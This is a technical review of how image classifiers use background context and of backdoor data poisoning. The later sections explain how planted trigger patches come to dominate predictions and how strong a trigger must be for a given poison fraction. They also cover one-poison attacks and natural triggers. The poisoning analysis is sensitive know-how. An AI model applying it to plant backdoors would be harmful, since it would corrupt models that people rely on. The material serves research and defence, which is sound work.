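Using backgrounds lowers the training loss only if they predict the label. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training a network on composites whose backgrounds came from random classes. They labelled each composite with the class of its object. The table compares this network's accuracy with that of one trained on the ordinary versions of the images.

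| Test images | Trained on ordinary images | Trained on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 86.0% | 73.2% |
| Same-class backgrounds | 73.8% | 71.3% |
| Random-class backgrounds | 53.6% | 71.5% |
| Backgrounds of the next class | 48.8% | 71.1% |
| Objects on black | 63.2% | 74.9% |
| Backgrounds only | 40.5% | 14.6% |

The background gap went from about 20 points to zero. The paper's text reports gains of 17.3 points on random-class backgrounds and 22.3 points on backgrounds of the next class, though its table shows a slightly larger gain on random-class backgrounds. The new network scored about 15% from backgrounds alone, not far above chance.

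Training on random backgrounds seems to lower accuracy on ordinary photographs by 12.7 points. Another of the paper's results suggests that little of this loss comes from losing the background as a clue. A network trained on composites with same-class backgrounds, which could still use that clue, scored 75.0% on ordinary photographs, only 1.8 points more than the network trained on random backgrounds. Most of the loss seems to come from training on cut-out objects and testing on ordinary photographs, so better composites might recover much of it. Researchers have since also tried random backgrounds as a defence against backdoors.

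### Stronger models use backgrounds more and lose less

As networks get better at recognising objects, they also get better at classifying backgrounds. Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, tested 32 ImageNet networks on photographs in which a white patch covered the object. Of the seven networks they list in detail, the weakest, a ResNet-18, classified 0.89% of these photographs correctly, and the strongest classified 5.88% correctly. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would be correct 0.1% of the time.

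They then kept the objects and replaced the backgrounds with white or with textures. Every network lost accuracy, but the stronger ones lost less. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern in their networks. As ImageNet accuracy rose, accuracy on backgrounds alone rose slowly, while the background gap tended to shrink.

These findings are compatible. A stronger network extracts more information from a bare background, but when the object is present, it also extracts more from the object, which usually outweighs the background. Part of the rise may also come from objects that were left visible. Sehwag and colleagues note that the boxes in ImageNet sometimes miss objects, for example when a picture contains several ants and only some are marked. The white patch then leaves the other ants uncovered, and a stronger network may be better at recognising them.

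Because of this, the accuracy of a network on backgrounds alone is a poor guide to how easily a background will change its predictions.

### Context as legitimate evidence

The background is often good evidence of what an object is. If a distant bird is only a grey blur on a lake, "duck" is a better guess than "pigeon", and a classifier that ignored the lake would make more mistakes. People use context too, as Xiao and colleagues note, and they add that the background may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted. Unexpected surroundings also make objects harder for people to recognise.

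Whether the lake counts as relevant also depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that if the task is to classify birds by habitat, the model should use the water, and the bird's features become the misleading clue.

The objection is a good reason not to treat every background gap as an error. It is a weaker defence of the gaps that Xiao and colleagues measured, since people can recognise the object in most ImageNet photographs without the background. The networks were depending on context where the object should have been enough. The objection also doesn't apply to planted triggers, because a red square in the corner is evidence for "dog" only in the data that the attacker altered, whereas water appears with ducks outside the training set too.

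### Why heatmaps are weak evidence

Heatmaps are popular because they need no new images. Xiao and colleagues used them to compare their networks. In the two examples they show, the heatmaps for the network trained on random backgrounds had more highlighted pixels on the object. This agrees with the accuracy figures, but two kinds of error make heatmaps unreliable by themselves.

A heatmap can highlight the background because of information that came from the object. In a vision transformer, every square of the image exchanges information with every other, so features computed at a patch of grass may contain information about the dog. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) examined which class models predicted at separate locations in an image. In background regions, two transformer-based models predicted the object's class at rates of 89% and 90%. These rates fell to 36% and 38% when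 the researchers covered the object, so most of the apparent background evidence had come from the object. Convolutional networks had much lower rates even with the object visible.

A map confined to the object can also hide a dependence on the background. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of restricting a classifier of 200 bird species to the bird. One masks the background in the input. The other lets the network process the whole image and masks the background only in the final features. On ordinary photographs the two were almost equally accurate, at 91.4% and 90.7%. On birds pasted onto unfamiliar backgrounds, masking the input gave 88.8% accuracy and masking the features only 74.8%. Information from the background had already reached the features inside the bird's outline, but a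 map of those features would have shown only the bird.

### Where current models stand

The 2020 figures are out of date, but researchers still use ImageNet-9. For example, *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) applies it to 24 off-the-shelf classifiers and 48 models trained on different versions of the dataset. Aniraj and colleagues report recent background gaps, as does *LeVLJEPA* (2026), which proposes a new way to train models on captioned images.

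| Model | Accuracy on random-class backgrounds | Background gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, modern training | 87.4% | 4.7 points | Aniraj and colleagues |
| DINOv2, base size | 87.1% | 6.0 points | Aniraj and colleagues |
| DINOv2, large size | 90.2% | 5.3 points | Aniraj and colleagues |
| Object-masking model | 91.1% | 2.4 points | Aniraj and colleagues |
| CLIP-style encoder | 77.3% | 12.1 points | *LeVLJEPA* |
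| SigLIP-style encoder | 78.4% | 11.1 points | *LeVLJEPA* |
| LeVLJEPA encoder | 79.8% | 11.3 points | *LeVLJEPA* |

DINOv2 is a vision transformer that learns from images without labels. Although more effort went into training it, its gap is no smaller than that of a well-trained ResNet-152. The object-masking model first selects the regions belonging to the object, then passes only those regions to a second stage. It has the smallest gap, but the gap is not zero, perhaps because the first stage still processes the whole image, so the background can affect which regions it selects.

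The comparison is unfair to the last three models, which do much worse than the others. Their figures come from simple classifiers trained on the nine classes, on top of fixed encoders, while the other models use ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In 2020, a ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes had a background gap more than twice as large as one trained on all 1,000. *LeVLJEPA* describes its encoder as less sensitive to backgrounds, but bases this on the fall in accuracy from the original photographs, which includes the effects of cutting and pasting. Its background gap is no smaller than SigLIP's.

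The effect is also uneven, which an average gap doesn't show. In the November 2026 study of 40 ImageNet classifiers, Li used half of them to find the hardest way of assigning eight backgrounds to eight kinds of object, then tested the other half on new photographs. To exclude effects of pasting, Li pasted each object back into its own surroundings and left out classifiers whose number of correct answers changed noticeably. For the 14 that remained, average accuracy was 50.3% with random assignments and 43.7% with the hardest one. All 14 did worse on the hardest assignment, and those with the lowest ImageNet accuracy tended to lose the most, as in 2020.

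Two combinations, aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, caused the largest losses. Without those objects and backgrounds, the hardest assignment caused a loss of only about 3 points. The same backgrounds therefore cause problems for many classifiers, but only with certain objects. None of the eight backgrounds had much effect on the classification of dogs.

### Vision-language models

CLIP and SigLIP learn from captioned images and can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird". In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested two CLIP models and one SigLIP model, without further training, on birds pasted onto land or water. They moved the same bird between land and water backgrounds and, as a control, between backgrounds of the same type. In all 12 comparisons, a matching background raised accuracy and a mismatched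 one lowered it.

The background also affected the models' confidence, which a test that counts only right and wrong labels does not measure. Sahoo and colleagues had the models answer only when the best label was far enough ahead of the second best, and chose the threshold so that the models would answer about 80% of the time. For some combinations of bird and background, the models answered 13 to 22 percentage points less often than average.

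Other measurements of these models are harder to interpret. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 classes into 20 kinds of scene. The accuracy of one CLIP model fell by an average of 23.8 points, with almost no loss for some classes and more than 50 points for others. But when the researchers masked groups of image regions to find which ones had caused each mistake, they attributed only 15.6% of the mistakes to the background. Another 43.7% were confusions between similar classes, such as two species of ape.

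Neither number is an exact measure of background reliance. The editing model may have altered the objects as well as the scenes, which would inflate the fall in accuracy. A new background could also change a prediction from one ape to another even if the most important region was the ape's face, so the 15.6% may be too low.

CounterAnimals, a popular benchmark, has a similar problem. It compares real photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that CLIP models still did worse on the uncommon set after the researchers replaced the backgrounds with grey. The animals in the uncommon set must also be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as their pose.

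Across 18 CLIP and SigLIP models, Agarwal and colleagues attributed between 14% and 36% of the mistakes on new backgrounds to the background. Larger models were not consistently better. Shrinking the object raised the share for every model, to as much as 51%, as one would expect if models, like people, rely more on context when the object provides less information.

The evidence is less direct for models that hold conversations about images. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Qwen3-VL and two other models whether particular objects were present in photographs. On 50 questions about objects that fitted the scene, the models scored between 96 and 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed objects with false alarms. They scored about 60 on 50 questions about the same photographs in which the scene suggested the wrong answer. On the full benchmark of 2,000 questions, GPT-5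 scored 78.6 and Qwen3-VL 79.6. These results are consistent with reliance on context but do not isolate its effect, because the researchers changed the object in the question rather than the background, and an unexpected object may also be smaller or harder to see.

Training can greatly reduce these models' reliance on the background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports more than 90% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background, even though every waterbird in the training set was on water and every landbird on land. Training can also increase that reliance. When Aniraj and colleagues used DINOv2 to classify the 200 bird species, fine-tuning the whole network instead of training only a classifier on top raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from 89.2% to 91.6%, but lowered it on unfamiliar backgrounds from 76.6% to 68.4%.

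## How training turns a small background patch into a decisive signal

A planted patch is an extreme case of a background that helps predict the label, because all 500 images with the patch in the dog example are labeled "dog". A model with only two inputs is enough to show how training on these images lets a few patch pixels outweigh all the pixels that show a cat.

### A patched cat with the label "dog"

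Suppose a model chooses between "dog" and "cat" by computing a score

s = c + w * p

Here c is the evidence from the object, positive for dogs and negative for cats. The input p is 1 if the patch is present and 0 otherwise. The patch's weight, w, starts at zero. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(-s)), turns the score s into the probability of "dog".

If the model already recognises cats well, a typical cat might have c = -5, which gives "dog" a probability of 0.7%. The loss is then 0.007 for an unaltered cat with the correct label and 5.0 for a patched cat, because the attacker has changed the patched cat's label to "dog".

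Training changes w according to how quickly the loss falls as w rises. For an image labelled "dog", this rate is p times the model's probability for "cat". For an image labelled "cat", it is minus p times the model's probability for "dog". The patched cat therefore raises w at a rate of 0.993, close to the maximum of 1. All 500 patched images raise w, including the horses and trucks. The other 49,500 images are clean, so they have p = 0 and don't affect w.

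The weight w rises until the patch affects the output more than the cat does. At 5, the two cancel out and each label has a probability of 50%. At 8, the probability of "dog" is 95%. The rise then slows because the loss is already small. With a step size of 0.1, a loss averaged over all 50,000 images, and every patched object favouring its own class by 5, w takes about 6,000 steps to reach 5 and another 150,000 to reach 10. A patch of several pixels is faster to learn. If nine pixels each have a weight and the weights rise together, their combined contribution grows nine times as fast, which may be one reason larger patches worked better in the experiments of Abad and colleagues.

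The model could also lower the loss on patched cats by treating all cats as slightly more dog-like, but only about 56 of the 5,000 cats are mislabelled. If it couldn't use the patch, the best it could do would be to give every cat a 1.1% probability of being a dog, which corresponds to c = -4.5 instead of -5. It would still classify nearly all cats correctly, including the patched ones. Only the patch separates the mislabelled cats from the rest, so only its weight can remove the remaining loss, which is also why clean accuracy barely changes.

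Unlike the patch's weight, the weight of grass levels off during training, because grass appears behind several kinds of animal. Suppose 40% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures contain grass, and the presence of grass is unrelated to how clearly the animal shows. Dogs on grass raise the weight of grass and cats on grass lower it. The two effects cancel at a weight of about 1, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the odds of grass in dog pictures (0.4/0.6) to the odds in cat pictures (0.2/0.8). A weight of 1 can decide an unclear picture but cannot overturn a score of 5, and collecting more photographs with the same proportions would not increase it. No image with another label contains the patch, so its weight keeps growing until training ends or a penalty on large weights stops it.

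A real network receives pixels rather than a ready-made input p, so it also has to learn to detect the patch. In a two-layer network, the patch's contribution is a filter's response multiplied by the weight the next layer gives that filter. The larger either one is, the faster the other grows, so the contribution grows slowly at first and then accelerates. The starting weights are random, so some filters will usually respond a little to a bright square, which is enough to start the process. One would expect this process to produce a few filters that respond only to the trigger, like those in BadNets' digit network.

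### Why distance from the object is no barrier

In the two-input model, the patch and the object affect each other only through their sum, and the formula doesn't include the distance between them. The same is largely true of many convolutional networks. Their filters apply everywhere in the image, and the last convolutional layer produces a grid of features, seven by seven in a standard ResNet-50. Global average pooling takes the mean of each feature over the 49 cells, and the final layer computes the class scores from these means. A strong response in one cell changes the mean by the same amount whether the cell is next to the horse or in the far corner.

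Averaging dilutes the response. If only one cell responds to the patch, that cell has to contribute more than 245 units to add more than 5 to the score. But even a very large response to the patch doesn't affect how clean images are classified, because they don't contain the patch.

A vision transformer has a more direct route. Its squares exchange information in every layer through a mechanism called attention, so the corner can affect the features at the horse's head in a single step. A background patch can still fail if the network blocks this route, for example by discarding background squares early, as some mixture-of-experts models do.

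Semantic segmentation is a harder test of whether distance matters, because the model has to label every pixel instead of the whole image. Lan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, trained models on street scenes to mislabel cars when a small Hello Kitty picture appeared elsewhere in the scene. In the poisoned images, they put the picture on a wall, a pavement or anything else except a car, and changed the car pixels' labels to "road". The picture covered about 0.6% of the image.

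They then tested the trigger at different distances from the nearest car, in images 1,024 pixels wide. The table gives the percentage of car pixels that one convolutional model labelled as road when 15% of its training images were poisoned. A model without a backdoor labelled about 0.1% of car pixels as road.

| How they poisoned the training images | 0–60 pixels away | 60–90 | 90–120 | 120–150 |
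|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger at random places | 82.3% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 73.5% |
| Trigger always close to a car | 94.6% | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.1% |
| Random places, some other pixels relabelled at random | 96.1% | 96.3% | 95.3% | 94.3% |

When the trigger's position varied in training, moving it further from the car at test time lowered the attack's success rate by at most nine percentage points. Distance mattered much more when the trigger had always been close to a car in training. With only 1% of the images poisoned, the success rate then fell from 54.9% at the shortest distance to 9.4% at the longest. Most of the effect of distance therefore comes from where the trigger appeared in training, although the smaller decline for random positions suggests that pixels near the car have somewhat more influence even when training doesn't favor them.

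Lan and colleagues attribute the results to context aggregation. A segmentation model uses a pixel's surroundings to classify it, since a grey patch is more likely to be part of a car if there are wheels below it. They think the random relabelling helped because it forced the model to use more of the image. A transformer also learned the backdoor better than the convolutional models did, which they attribute to its access to the whole scene.

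The backdoored models must have learned to combine evidence of a car in one place with the presence of the trigger in another. If they had only raised the score for "road" everywhere, they would have labelled buildings and trees as road too. On pixels outside the cars, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 70.8% with the trigger present, compared with 71.4% for the clean model. In 265 video frames of real streets with a large printed trigger, the model still labelled 60% of the car pixels as road.

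Training can also make the trigger's position matter. *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes instance-level attacks, in which only the car carrying the trigger disappears and other cars keep their correct labels. It also describes attacks that create objects on empty background, and reports that transformers and the Segment Anything Model, a large general-purpose segmentation model, are vulnerable. The overview in *ConSeg* (2025) includes a similar attack in which the trigger's position determines which object the model mislabels. A network can thus learn to respond to a trigger anywhere in the scene or only to one on a particular object, depending on the labels in the poisoned images.

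### How strong the trigger has to be

The two-input model treats the patch as either present or absent. Real patches can be faint or bright, and the pixels they cover also vary in clean images, which makes a faint patch harder to detect. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculate how strong a trigger has to be for a given amount of poison. Their model has two classes, a source class that the attacker alters (say, cats) and a target class (dogs). The training data form three clusters:

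| Cluster | Share of the data | Centre | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cats | (1 - π)/2 | μ | cat |
| Dogs | 1/2 | -μ | dog |
| Patched cats | π/2 | μ + αv | dog |

The poison fraction π is a share of the source class, so π = 0.01 means 1% of the cats and 0.5% of all the images. The fraction in the dog example is similar, at about 1.1% of each class other than dogs. The unit vector v is the trigger's direction, and α is its strength. For a one-pixel trigger, v is the direction of that pixel's brightness, and α is the change in brightness.

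All three clusters have the same bell-shaped spread around their centres. The covariance matrix Σ describes it by recording how much each pixel varies within a class and how far different pixels vary together. Two numbers then summarise the problem:

S = √(μ'Σ⁻¹μ)

T = √(v'Σ⁻¹v)

S is the ratio of the class signal's strength to the within-class variation. At S = 1.5, the best possible classifier labels 93% of clean images correctly. T is the same ratio for a trigger of strength one, so αT is the size of the actual trigger in units of within-class variation.

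Seddik and Seddik compare two classifiers. One is linear and gives each pixel a fixed weight. The other adds a single squared feature:

f(x) = w'x + (β/2)(u'x)² + c

The direction u can adapt to the data, which represents how a neural network learns its own features. The exact results assume that u is the direction that responds most to the trigger. This is a moderate idealisation. In one setting where u was trained along with everything else, its response to the trigger was between 64% and 95% of the maximum.

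In the linear classifier, training gives the trigger direction a weight roughly proportional to πα, because more poisoned images and a stronger trigger both increase it. Adding the trigger to a test image moves it by α in that direction, so the trigger's effect on the score is proportional to πα². To keep this effect constant as the attacker reduces π, α has to grow as π^(-1/2). For example, an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many images needs a trigger ten times as strong.

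For the squared feature, β is zero without poison and roughly proportional to πα² with it. The feature contributes another α² on a triggered image, so the effect is proportional to πα⁴, and the required trigger strength grows only as π^(-1/4) as π shrinks. With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger needs to be only 3.2 times as strong. In both cases, a small π reduces clean accuracy very little, by an amount of order π².

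For an attack success rate a, let z be the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability a. The required strengths are

k = S(S + z)/(1 + 2S²)

linear: α = (1/T) × [2k/((1 - k)π)]^(1/2)

feature learning: α = (1/T) × [4k/((1 - k)π)]^(1/4)

These formulas hold in the limit of small poison fractions and strong triggers, and they assume the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes. With S = 1.5 and a success rate of 90%, z is 1.28 and k is 0.76. At π = 0.01, the linear classifier needs a strength of about 25/T and the feature-learning classifier about 6/T.

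### Why near-constant background is cheap

If the trigger is a single pixel that varies independently of the others, with standard deviation σ, then T = 1/σ. The required change in brightness is 25σ for the linear classifier and 6σ with feature learning. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, this gives:

| Pixel | σ | Change needed, linear | Change needed, feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|
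| Nearly constant background | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Strongly varying region | 0.25 | 6.3 | 1.5 |

A pixel's brightness cannot change by more than 1, so a one-pixel trigger in the varying region is impossible for both classifiers. In the nearly constant background, a change of about an eighth of the brightness range is enough with feature learning. The change needed depends on how much the pixel varies within a class, not on whether it belongs to the object. A trigger in plain sky or the black margin around a digit needs only a small change, while one in busy foliage may need as large a change as one in fur.

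A larger patch needs a smaller change per pixel. With nine independent pixels, the feature-learning classifier needs each to change by only about 2σ, which is 0.5 even in the varying region. But neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to get brighter or darker together, so a uniform square looks more like ordinary variation, and enlarging it reduces the required change by less. If all nine pixels always had the same brightness, each would again have to change by 6σ. Sharp contrasts within the patch are easier to detect because they are less common in clean images.

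The calculation treats the trigger as an amount added to each pixel, whereas a real patch replaces the pixels. The two are almost the same on a nearly constant background, but when the background varies, replacement also removes the natural variation under the patch. The calculation leaves out this effect.

In Seddik and Seddik's formula, T contains the inverse of Σ, so high variance in the trigger's direction makes T small and the required strength, which is proportional to 1/T, large. Their text states the opposite, that T is large when the trigger points in directions in which the data already vary, and that a trigger in a high-variance direction needs less strength. The text appears to be mistaken, since the formula follows from their model.

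In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) reach the same conclusion as the formula in a different way. They prove that, for normally distributed data and a trigger of fixed size, the direction of smallest variance is best for the attacker. They also prove that if the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any size above zero in that direction eventually succeeds as the training set grows. This result allows the error to exceed the clean model's by a constant factor.

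Their experiment with a square in the bottom right corner fits this. They trained networks with squares of different brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255. On MNIST, where the corner is always black, a value of 3 gave an attack success rate of 91%. On CIFAR-10, where the corner varies, a value of 15 gave 87%, and it took 30 to reach 99%. The two datasets differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive. The faintest trigger also reduced clean accuracy on MNIST, which was 89% at a value of 3 and 99% at 30. If clean and triggered images are hard to tell apart, the model will mistake some clean images for triggered ones and some triggered images for clean ones.

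### What the image experiments test

Seddik and Seddik checked their formulas by estimating the class centres and covariance from pairs of classes in three image collections and predicting how the required strength would change with the poison fraction. The fitted slopes were close to -1/2 for the linear classifier and -1/4 for the one with the squared feature. The table gives some of their other results, for π = 0.01 and α = 3.

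| Data | Clean accuracy, linear | Clean accuracy, feature learning | Attack success, linear | Attack success, feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 93% | 93% | 14% | 30% |
| MNIST, 3s and 8s | 85% | 97% | 28% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pullovers and coats | 94% | 97% | 10% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ships and birds | 66% | 72% | 28% | 97% |

Feature learning made the backdoor much easier to plant in every case. But the fitted slopes come from training points sampled from a normal distribution with the same centres and covariance as the images, so those results test the mathematics rather than photographs with patches on them. Clean accuracy also differs between the two classifiers on all three image collections, although the theory predicts it should be the same, so something other than the response to the trigger must also have differed.

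The authors used the direction of greatest variance within the classes as the trigger in these experiments, to imitate a stealthy attacker. According to their formula, a trigger in this direction needs the most strength, so a small patch on plain background should need less. The limiting formula also somewhat overestimates the success rate. For the synthetic data with π = 0.01 and α = 5, it predicts 77% with feature learning, but the trained models reached 70%. The 6/T in the worked example therefore slightly underestimates the strength needed.

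Khan and Abusaqer's linear classifiers had attack success rates above 96% with a white square, even though triggers are hard for linear models to learn. This trigger was easier to learn because they poisoned at least 5% of the data, which made π larger, and put the square in a corner where most images of digits or clothing are dark, which made σ small.

### Spare capacity

If clean data never vary in some direction, a model can use that direction for something else. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* turns this idea into a condition for when a backdoor is possible. Its central quantity is memorization capacity, the number of separate groups of inputs, none of which occur in clean data, that a type of model could label in any way while still classifying the clean data correctly. Photographs with the attacker's patch form such a group.

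The paper proves that an attack meeting its definition of success exists if and only if the model can memorise at least one group of patched images in this sense. If an image consists of d numbers but clean images vary in only s independent directions, a linear classifier has a memorisation capacity of at least d - s. Each corner pixel that is always black in MNIST adds one. If d is large enough compared with s, even a random pattern will work with high probability, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the data look like.

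Some models are safe from backdoors because they have no spare capacity to learn anything extra. If the clean data fill a solid region of the space and the model can only draw a flat boundary through its centre, any change to the boundary misclassifies some clean inputs. Image classifiers have plenty of spare capacity, since photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrays and networks can draw very complicated boundaries.

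The number of poisoned images that guarantees success depends on the model's complexity and the attacker's target success rate, but not on the number of clean images. The poison rate can therefore be arbitrarily small if the dataset is large enough. The guarantee is very loose, though. For a linear classifier of CIFAR-10-sized images and a 90% success rate, the formula gives about 30,000 poisoned images before multiplying by an unspecified constant, while experiments succeed with 500.

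Seddik and Seddik find that the fraction of poisoned images matters, not the number. The difference comes from what each theory assumes about the clean data. In their model, clean images vary in every direction, including the trigger's, so the patch's weight adds noise to clean images' scores, and training has to balance that noise against the weight's benefit on poisoned images. If clean images don't vary in the trigger's direction, as the other theory assumes, adding more of them doesn't affect the weight.

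Memorization capacity also means only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The theorem assumes a learner that always finds a classifier with no errors on the poisoned training set. Gradient descent does not guarantee this in general, but the two-input model shows why it can easily learn a patch that appears only with one label.

### A single poisoned image

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that, under certain conditions, one poisoned image can be enough to create a backdoor if clean images have no effect on a direction. Training their linear classifier minimises half the squared length of its weight vector, which discourages large weights, plus C times the total hinge loss over the training images. An image's hinge loss is zero once its score is on the correct side of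 zero by at least 1.

Suppose the poisoned image lies entirely in an unused direction, for example because its only bright pixels are always black in clean images. Let r be its length, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. If the classifier gives that direction a weight a, the image's score is ar. Increasing a lowers the loss at a rate of Cr and raises the penalty at a rate of a. When r is greater than 1/√C, the loss falls faster than the penalty rises until the score reaches 1, so the classifier learns the attacker's label. At the common setting C = 1, a length just over 1 is enough.

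In this case, the poisoned and clean linear classifiers also give the same outputs on clean images. Peinemann and colleagues checked this by adding an input that was zero in all the clean data. On 100 test examples, the two models' predictions were identical to two decimal places.

The general theorem doesn't require an unused direction. The attacker picks a random direction, which in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to every clean image. Let R be the length of the longest clean image, n the number of clean images and τ a limit on the cosine of the angle between any of them and the random direction. In the worst case, all the clean images oppose the poisoned one, with a combined effect of nτR. The poisoned image outweighs them if

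r > [nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)]/2

Setting τ to zero gives the earlier condition, r > 1/√C. The attacker has to know n, R, C, the training algorithm and a limit on the model's outputs, but doesn't need to see any of the clean images.

The guarantee requires an enormous poisoned image. With 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, τ would be roughly 0.08, so r would have to be about 4,000 times the length of the longest clean image. In practice, clean images do not all oppose the poison, and Peinemann and colleagues succeeded with a much smaller one. On CIFAR-10, sorted into vehicles and animals, a poisoned image no longer than the longest clean one caused every triggered test image to receive the attacker's label.

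They extend the proof to neural networks with wide layers, random starting weights that training changes only moderately, and no added constants. Without added constants, multiplying the input by ten also multiplies the output by ten, so an attacker can make the trigger so large that the original image hardly matters. The attack also requires a limit on how quickly the network's output changes near the poisoned image.

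These results don't mean that one photograph with a small sticker will backdoor an ordinary classifier. A trigger in a random direction changes every pixel, in the object and the background alike. Only a trigger confined to unused pixels corresponds to a small background patch. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the trigger added at test time was about four times as long as the longest clean image. Two clean images can differ by at most twice the length of the longest one, so the triggered images were well outside the range of real photographs.

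The theorem for linear classifiers also assumes that the losses are summed rather than averaged. If a developer averages the loss over n images and keeps the penalty on large weights fixed, each image has less influence as n grows. The length of the poisoned image then has to grow in proportion to the square root of n, even in an unused direction.

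## Planted triggers and misleading features that occur naturally

A planted patch affects a classifier in the same way as a misleading feature already in the photographs, because both predict the label in the training data. A trigger might still differ by being intentional, rare, unrelated to the object, or unusually strong, but there are real exceptions to each of these distinctions. For example, some patches that nobody planted can overturn a prediction, and some attacks add nothing to the training pictures.

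### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data. They start from robust statistics, the study of how to learn from partly corrupted data. Its methods assume something about the uncorrupted data, for example that they follow a bell-shaped distribution, and treat points that fit the distribution badly as suspicious. Almost no such description of the data exists for photographs.

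Suppose a dataset contains 500 images with a red square in the corner, all labelled "dog". An attacker may have added the squares, or a kennel may have stamped them on its own photographs. A procedure that uses only the data has to give the same answer in both cases, because the dataset is the same.

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures to show that a planted trigger can look natural. The labels were unchanged and still correct. Models trained on these pictures were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. Real photographs of cats in hats also exist, so a method that flagged the altered pictures for their hats would have to flag the real ones too.

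Two further examples involve no tampering with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier output "tennis ball". Liu and colleagues (2019), whom the paper cites, report that adding antlers to other animals and objects makes a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to output "deer".

The tennis ball and the antlers are less convincing examples than the hats. "Tennis ball" is one of ImageNet's classes, so the classifier's prediction matches something that is in the picture. Antlers are good evidence of a deer, and a classifier that ignored them would be less accurate. If a trigger were anything that pushes predictions towards one class when added to a picture, every recognisable object would be a trigger for its own class.

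The argument rests on examples rather than a proof, and it covers only what can be learned from the data. A dataset's owner often knows more, for instance that no kennel supplied the pictures. This is compatible with the paper's conclusion that every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack.

### Features that nobody planted

The best-known unplanted trigger is a tag on photographs of horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the collection's makers gathered the pictures automatically from Flickr, and that the horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found such a tag on about a fifth of the horse pictures and examined how two accurate classifiers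 responded to it.

One of the classifiers used Fisher vectors, an older technique without a deep network. For some horse pictures, its heatmaps were brightest in the lower left corner, where the tag was. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the output from "car" to "horse". The tag evidently worked much like a patch planted in the corner, though a few edited pictures are not enough to measure a success rate.

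Removing the tag hardly changed the output of the other classifier, a deep network. Both models could have used the tag, but only one did. The network had already been trained on other images, so it may have had good features for horses before it was trained on images with the tag. A feature of the data is therefore a natural trigger only for particular models.

The deep network had a different weakness. It accepts only square inputs, so the researchers' software padded the borders of oblong pictures. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it as a sign of an aeroplane even though it was not in the original photographs. Changing the method of padding strongly affected the output.

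Skin-cancer images provide the best measurements of a natural trigger. The ISIC archive, a public collection of skin photographs, contains many pictures with oval coloured patches beside the lesion. In 2020, Rieger and colleagues proposed a way to stop networks relying on these patches. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) then measured how much difference the patches make. In its copy of the data, 46% of the 19,298 benign images had a patch and none of the 2,506 malignant ones did.

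They trained a standard network on these images and pasted patches into pictures of malignant lesions. They discarded any picture in which the patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 test images. They also trained a second network on images in which they had painted artificial skin over the patches. The table gives the share of malignant lesions that each network classified as malignant.

| Training images | No patch at test time | Patch inserted beside the lesion |
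|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.6% | 19.1% |
| Patches painted out | 83.9% | 51.2% |

If "benign" were an attacker's target label, the attack success rate on the first network would be 80.9% with the patch and 11.4% without it. Painting artificial skin over the same area did not have a similar effect, so the change came from the patch rather than from the loss of the pixels underneath.

But the second network also lost 32.7 points, although it had never trained on images with patches. Nauta and colleagues suggest that this happened because the patches were unlike anything in its training data. The same cause might therefore explain less than half of the first network's 69.5-point loss, and the rest would come from the link between patches and benign lesions. In BadNets, a sticker also lowered the accuracy of a sign detector that had no backdoor, but by less.

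Natural triggers may also arise when people collect images and captions from the web without checking them. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for oddities in the 2.3 million image-caption pairs they could still download from CC3M, a web dataset. They found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption, about 0.03% of the data. This could be enough for a backdoor, since in their own attacks on a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, a planted patch reached 100% success with 0.01% of the data poisoned.

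To test whether models had learned the cake as a trigger, Huang and colleagues searched for a pattern that would make a model match any picture with the cake caption. They did this for their own model and for a public one trained on CC12M, a larger dataset. When they added the patterns to ImageNet pictures, the success rate was 92.4% for their own model and 98.9% for the public one.

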